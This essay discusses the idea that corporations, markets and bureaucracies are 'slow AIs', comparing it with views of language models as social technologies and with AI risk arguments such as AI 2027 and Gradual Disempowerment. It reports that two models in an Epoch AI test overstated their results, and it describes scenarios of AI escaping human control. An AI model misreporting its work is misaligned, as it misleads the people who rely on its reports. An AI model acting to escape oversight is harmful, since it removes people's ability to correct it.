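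In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and said they appeared between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. Each company has an open goal, such as making cars, and a hidden goal of bringing in revenue. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the open goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that money arrives regardless. Stross compares this to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. He concedes that real companies have several aims at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. The talk does not mention Shalizi.

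Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, had published a similar argument that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because its job is to pick strawberries. Such an AI lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Chiang thinks corporations lack it too. Their managers are presumably capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. He does not mention Shalizi either. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) lists Stross, Chiang and the post's own author as people who held this view.

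The political scientist David Runciman gave the idea its longest treatment in *The Handover* (2023), which covers states as well as corporations and so comes closer to Shalizi's "public or private". Publishers Weekly's review summarizes the book's subject as the rise since the seventeenth century of "artificial persons" that outlive their members and process more information than any of them could. Runciman's literary agency, RCW, advertises the book with the claim that nobody says the Singularity has happened before, though Shalizi had said so thirteen years earlier. We can't tell from the agency's mistake whether Runciman had read Shalizi, but he didn't need Shalizi to reach the idea, since the concept of the state as an artificial person goes back to Hobbes.

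### How far a corporation resembles a superintelligence

Writers on AI risk have replied that corporations lack the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. The most thorough reply, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI risk. He grants that firms far exceed individuals at work that people can divide up. No single Boeing engineer could design an airliner as good as the company's. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have played the board game Go little better than the strongest player it could hire. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team that voted on each move over the internet.

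AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes thinking faster than people and thinking better than people from "collective superintelligence", which comes from combining many minds. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any existing organization. According to the article, ten thousand average physicists probably could not have discovered general relativity.

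Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to show why. Each member of a team proposes an idea, idea quality follows a bell curve, and the team keeps the best. If the average quality is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, the best of ten ideas scores about 131 on average, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. The team also has to recognize its best idea, and a brilliant idea may look like a mistake to every member.

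The model suits a chess move better than it suits research, where people build on each other's ideas. Einstein needed a geometry that mathematicians had spent decades developing. The argument also applies to firms more than to markets. Yudkowsky himself treats the share prices of large companies as efficient, meaning that nobody can predict their errors, and notes that a company's price often falls after its managers do something stupid. A share price can therefore be a better assessment of a firm than its leaders' own. That supports Shalizi's claim that markets calculate, though pricing shares well falls far short of being able to plan.

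Speed is a clearer difference between corporations and AI. A firm can do more work in a day by hiring more people, but it can't finish a single chain of thought faster than the people in it. Miles considers this a large part of why governments can keep up with companies. But governments don't always keep up. Stross points out that Uber had spread around the world by the time the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service, eight years after its founding. Uber was hard to control even though it was limited to human speed, because the court was slower. An AI that thought many times faster than its regulators would widen that gap.

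Firms are also poor at improving themselves. They can copy a procedure, as coffee chains do in thousands of shops, but not their best engineer. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company could copy and merge AI workers at will, unlike human staff. Yudkowsky adds that corporations rely on human brains to think, which no firm can redesign, and that attempts to make organizations smarter tend to bog them down in rules. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* avoids this objection by counting a firm's computers as part of the firm. A firm can improve its software, but the self-improvement then comes from the computers, as Yudkowsky expected.

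Yudkowsky's last major point is that corporations consist of people who can refuse to take part. Tobacco companies did great harm, but their employees would have refused to be turned into paperclips. Managers also fear prison, and they would not personally receive most of the gains from a crime committed for the company. This is a strong reason to think that no corporation would deliberately kill everyone, but only a weak reason to expect corporations to avoid lesser harms. Boudreaux cites the tens of millions of people whom governments killed in the twentieth century, and those governments also acted through staff who could have refused. Most harm is less visible than this to the people who contribute to it. Stross blames the car industry and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it for about 1.25 million road deaths a year, though hardly anyone in those businesses intends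 to kill people.

The car example is the best reply for Stross's side because it shows that an organization can do harm on a huge scale, and resist those who try to stop it, without superhuman ability. But it also counts partly against them, since governments made manufacturers fit seat belts and crumple zones, and cars are now much safer. Companies that lobby against a law or hire its enforcers weaken the control others have over them, but they don't escape it. The differences Yudkowsky describes matter most for whether people could lose control completely and permanently.

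### Two conclusions from one analogy

People who accept the comparison draw opposite lessons from it. Chiang concludes that fear of AI is misplaced fear of capitalism. He argues that technology billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies. This may explain why they believe in the danger, but the danger could still be real. To show that it isn't, Chiang needs a separate argument that AI will not acquire the power to act this way. He offers one, that AlphaGo Zero's methods could not produce a robot able to scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen, but it concerns the technology of 2017. Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

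Chiang's essay can also support the opposite conclusion. He finds it ironic that people hope to give AI good values when society has failed to teach corporations any. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) complained that the essay never settles whether AI is a problem. It argued that if corporations really are out of control, their example makes dangerous AI more believable. Stross accepts this inference. He thinks the existing checks on companies work badly and would work worse against machines that change faster than the law.

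The second conclusion follows more naturally from the analogy, though the analogy doesn't prove it, because every advantage that Yudkowsky attributes to a superintelligence would make it harder to control than a firm. A commenter on the Digitopoly post observed that failing to make companies behave ethically doesn't necessarily mean that ethical AI is difficult. Engineers choose how to train an AI and can test it before release, whereas a company's founders must work with employees who have their own aims. Those employees also keep a company from doing everything its owners might want, and an AI system that replaced them would have to get that restraint from its training.

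## Language models as the newest such system: the later work and the evidence from AI

In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) put large language models (LLMs) in the same family as markets and bureaucracies. An LLM is a statistical model that learns from very large bodies of text to predict and produce more of it. Farrell and Shalizi were responding to an internet meme that draws an LLM as a shoggoth behind a human mask and a smiley face. Shoggoths are shapeless servants that rebel against their makers in an H. P. Lovecraft novel. Farrell and Shalizi traced the meme's popularity to a fear among Silicon Valley rationalists that a Singularity is near. They replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy.

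Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay, explains what these systems have in common. Each condenses more knowledge than any one person could hold, and each looks monstrous to the people it harms. An LLM condenses writing in the same way. Farrell therefore sees the thing behind the mask as an unfamiliar view of what people have said and written, not as a resentful servant.

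Shalizi's own note on the essay, *On Shoggothim* (2023), explicitly includes the corporation among these systems, which the 2010 post did not. It also distinguishes LLMs, which take in the products of human intelligence, from the older systems, which "actually run on human beings", such as the traders in a market or the clerks in a ministry.

The Economist essay argued that people gain some freedom by setting the monsters against one another, for example by using bureaucracy to restrain markets and democracy to restrain bureaucrats. A blogger's reply, *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* (2023), objects that no such balance has existed since the 1970s. It argues that the market has remade its rivals, with government offices copying commercial management and voters learning to think like consumers. The objection doesn't dispute that these systems are alike, but it weakens the proposed remedy,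 which works only if the rival powers are roughly equal in strength.

### The library catalogue

The academic version, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in March 2025. It argues that people should stop thinking of these models mainly as intelligent agents. Alison Gopnik is a psychologist who studies how children learn, and the other authors are Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. A cultural technology, such as writing or print, changes how people pass on knowledge. A social technology, such as a market, reorganizes relations among people. Farrell and his colleagues think an LLM does both. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

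Shalizi set out the statistics behind this claim in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). An LLM assigns a probability to a sequence of words, which it can build up one word at a time:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text it learns from as probable as possible. A prompt supplies the first words, and the model samples its answer from its estimate of what would come next. Because the model treats similar contexts alike, it can respond sensibly to prompts that nobody has written before. If a user tells it to act as an agent, it produces the kind of text that follows a description of an agent. Shalizi concludes that LLMs have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one. He thinks fearing that they will become uncontrollable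 intelligences makes as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

Gopnik contributes a comparison between models and children. As Farrell explains in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), children are better at discovering new causal relationships because they can try things out on the world, while an LLM has only the text that other people wrote about it. Gopnik and her coauthors in *Science* therefore expect that more data and computing power will not turn large models into agents. Their argument covers only this kind of model, and they grant that an artificial system could in principle acquire these abilities, since human brains have them.

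The statistical account fits a model best when it has learned only from text. Developers then train it further by rewarding some answers over others, and Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that this tilts the model away from that text. If the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, the model learns to produce correct answers, which may differ from what people usually write.

Evans, who co-wrote the Science paper, has since moved a long way from Shalizi on this point. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that models rewarded only for accuracy began to write out debates among several perspectives, and that these debates account for the models' advantage on hard problems. It still treats LLMs as condensed social knowledge, citing the Science paper, but it also calls them minds and says that an intelligence explosion "is already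 here", spread across people and large numbers of interacting AI agents.

### Coarse-graining and the AI bureaucrat

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, the fullest statement of the view. They build on Herbert Simon, who worked in political science, economics and AI. Simon held that people cannot find the best solution to most problems, so they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough, and build institutions to do part of their thinking.

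Simon saw organizations and computer programs as closely related. In January 1956, while he and Allen Newell were waiting for a computer, they ran their theorem-proving program on people. Simon's wife, their three children and some graduate students each held a card with one subroutine or one part of the program's memory, and together they proved the theorems. Shalizi retells the story in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* and calls it AI's "primal scene".

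According to Farrell and Shalizi, all such systems rely on coarse-graining, which means keeping some features of a complex reality and discarding the rest. A battery maker sees the price of lithium but not how miners extract it. A census category groups people with very different lives so that officials can count them. An LLM keeps the common patterns in its training text. Because it is trained to perform well on average, it does worst on rare or new cases, and it may give no sign that anything is wrong.

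The details a summary omits can determine who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Owners of grain elevators could then mix poor grain with just enough good grain to reach a more valuable grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect this problem to be worse with AI, since some of the categories inside a model may not match any human concept.

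Most of the paper concerns government. Farrell and Shalizi oppose the idea that officials exist to carry out a leader's orders and that AI would carry out those orders without distorting them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) suggested that one vast AI system might complete all of a bureaucracy's tasks, although they warned that liberty could suffer. Farrell and Shalizi think such ideas helped justify DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration. One of them asked a person close to the project whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that human-level AI would arrive in 2026, and the government would then have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

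Farrell and Shalizi's main objection is that officials must choose between goals that have no common scale. For example, the Work Projects Administration, a US agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. An optimizer needs a measure to maximize, and deciding how much each goal should count is the political question. They add that LLMs are not optimizers, even though an optimizer adjusts their parameters during training.

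Farrell and Shalizi expect mixed results. The branches of the US military use different terms for the same things, and LLMs could translate between them, though easy translation may hide differences in how the branches work. An AI system could connect paper files in Nebraska with statistics from Florida. Chinese leaders could use AI reports to check on provincial officials, but those officials already manipulate growth figures and could also shape the documents the reports are based on. An AI summary of public comments would pick up common complaints but could miss a letter that describes a new problem. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope.

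The argument about goals refutes the claim that a machine could find the objectively right balance, but it does not show that human officials are irreplaceable, because they cannot find that balance either. A government might accept an AI system that is about as good as its officials at finding an acceptable balance and costs much less. The point about optimizers is also limited, because although an LLM on its own may not search for the highest-scoring action, a larger system does if it has an LLM propose many solutions, tests each one and keeps the best.

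### A Singularity without an end date

In 2010 Shalizi wrote that the Singularity was over by the end of 1918. In *AI as Social Technology*, he and Farrell write that it "began two centuries ago" and treat AI as another stage of the "Long Industrial Revolution", their name for the period of technical and institutional change since then. The Economist essay had already dropped the end date. In a 2023 post, Farrell attributed the version without an end date to Shalizi's 2010 post, which he misdated to 2012. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell made the change explicit by quoting the 2010 post and proposing to "dump" the claim about 1918.

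The revised claim fits the economic record better, since most of the rise in incomes came after 1918. But it rules out the original post's simplest reply to Vinge, which is that a future machine cannot bring about a Singularity that is already over. If the Singularity is still under way, its next stage could be larger than all the earlier ones, and their history cannot rule that out.

Farrell compares this "Slow Singularity" with two other accounts of AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, companies use AI to speed up AI research until, within a few years, it surpasses people and begins to escape their control. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adapt. They note that much of air traffic control still uses technology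 from the middle of the last century. Farrell says the two sides disagree about speed and about whether AI will have aims of its own, which he calls the question of shoggoths. He finds his own view easier to reach from Narayanan and Kapoor's than from *AI 2027*, but denies that it is a compromise. He thinks the word "normal" makes past technological change sound too tame, since it involved fierce political struggles over who would benefit.

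His disagreement with *AI 2027* depends on a claim in the 2026 paper that treating large models as "self-motivated agents in the making" is a category error. Asking what colour the number seven is would be a category error, because no discovery could make the question sensible. But whether engineers can turn language models into agents is an empirical question, and the Science authors treated it as one when they allowed for agent-like systems in the future. Evans and colleagues also point out that corporations and states act with a collective agency that no single member fully controls, which suggests that a social technology can also be an agent.

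Published replies have mostly attacked other points. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* agrees with the 2026 paper but complains that it never explains why the myth of the Singularity took hold. The reply offers the Marxist explanation that people under capitalism mistake relations among themselves for independent things with their own power. This may explain why people believe the myth, but it cannot show that the myth is false. William Cullerne Bown argued that LLMs are only a cultural technology, because a market yields a single number and an election yields a winner. Farrell answered that bureaucratic classifications, like LLMs, serve many purposes.

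DeLong, a sympathetic reader, raises a more serious difficulty. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, he accepts that markets and bureaucracies are "slow-AI" but describes the new systems as fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous. Because the older systems were slow, people had time to build the institutions that restrained them.

Shalizi's 2010 post also gives a reason to worry about LLMs even if he is right that they are not agents. It describes markets and bureaucracies as having no purposes, yet treating people "like straw dogs", with indifference. If a system can do that without being an agent, then showing that LLMs are not agents is not enough to establish that they are safe.

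### If the systems no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a warning of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative. AI that did the same work better or more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or any AI seeking power.

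Their case is easiest to follow in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and workers receive about 60 per cent of that output in pay. Businesses supply coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere by default, and businesses would produce for whoever had it. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. People would also stop learning skills that AI seemed about to match, which would speed up the change.

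States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research linking that need to the spread of schooling and political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. As a partial precedent, they point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies and policed by machines would have even less reason to listen to its citizens. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so the precedent isn't decisive, but Norway still needed its citizens for almost everything else.

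The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, so a creed that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such a creed going without human believers.

In the milder outcome, people grow richer but their share of influence over events shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one system would protect people from another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening democratic control and studying how to align whole societies, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

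Much of this matches Shalizi's picture of large impersonal systems that nobody fully controls and that can harm people without any intent. But Shalizi counts the older systems' reliance on human beings among the things that make them monstrous, while Kulveit and colleagues think it is the main reason those systems have not been worse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out organized opposition. He expects the approach of advanced AI to provoke conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. His objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion, though they do not estimate how often this would succeed.

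Some historical evidence supports Jedlička. Farrell and colleagues note that deposit insurance, securities regulation and election law came from long campaigns to restrain earlier social technologies. But many of the people who won reforms in the industrial age could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, and AI could make those threats much weaker. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed while institutions still need people to work, pay taxes and fight.

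How long that lasts depends on how much human work AI can do. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that AI handles unusual cases badly, organizations will need people for those cases even after they automate the rest.

### Ability and agency in late 2026

Recent mathematics challenges the comparison with a library catalogue. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed two heavily AI-assisted proofs released that month. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved a similar result for the Euler equations. Mathematicians call this kind of blow-up a singularity. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

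In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, and the paper gives a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

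A catalogue can only direct readers to proofs that somebody has already written. Shalizi could reply that the models recombined known techniques, and he and his *Science* co-authors did expect large models to reveal connections that no individual had seen. But by that standard, much of what mathematicians do would also count as cataloguing. Other scholars had left more room for such results. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites work from 2023 that already described AI systems as a source of new cultural traits, including scientific findings. The proofs are weaker evidence against Gopnik's argument about children, because a mathematician can check a proof without experimenting on the physical world.

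One test of AI research itself gave a weaker result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one. The test counts against the idea that those models could drive the feedback loop in *AI 2027* on their own, but it covers a single task and can't show how long the gap with human researchers will last.

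Neither kind of evidence settles whether the models are agents. The Science paper lists what intelligent agents do: they act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. The proofs show great ability, but a system can solve a problem without having chosen it or caring about the answer. The models in Epoch's test failed, but they ran experiments and adjusted to the results, which is closer to the first three items than anything a catalogue does. People had set the goal in that test, so it provides no evidence about whether the models can design new goals.

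Kulveit and colleagues' warning doesn't depend on the fourth item, because an employer who replaces a mathematician or a clerk needs only a system that does the work, whether or not it has goals of its own. The proofs therefore support the warning's premise in one demanding field. Epoch's result, however, suggests that the first two models it tested could not yet replace the people who invent training methods.
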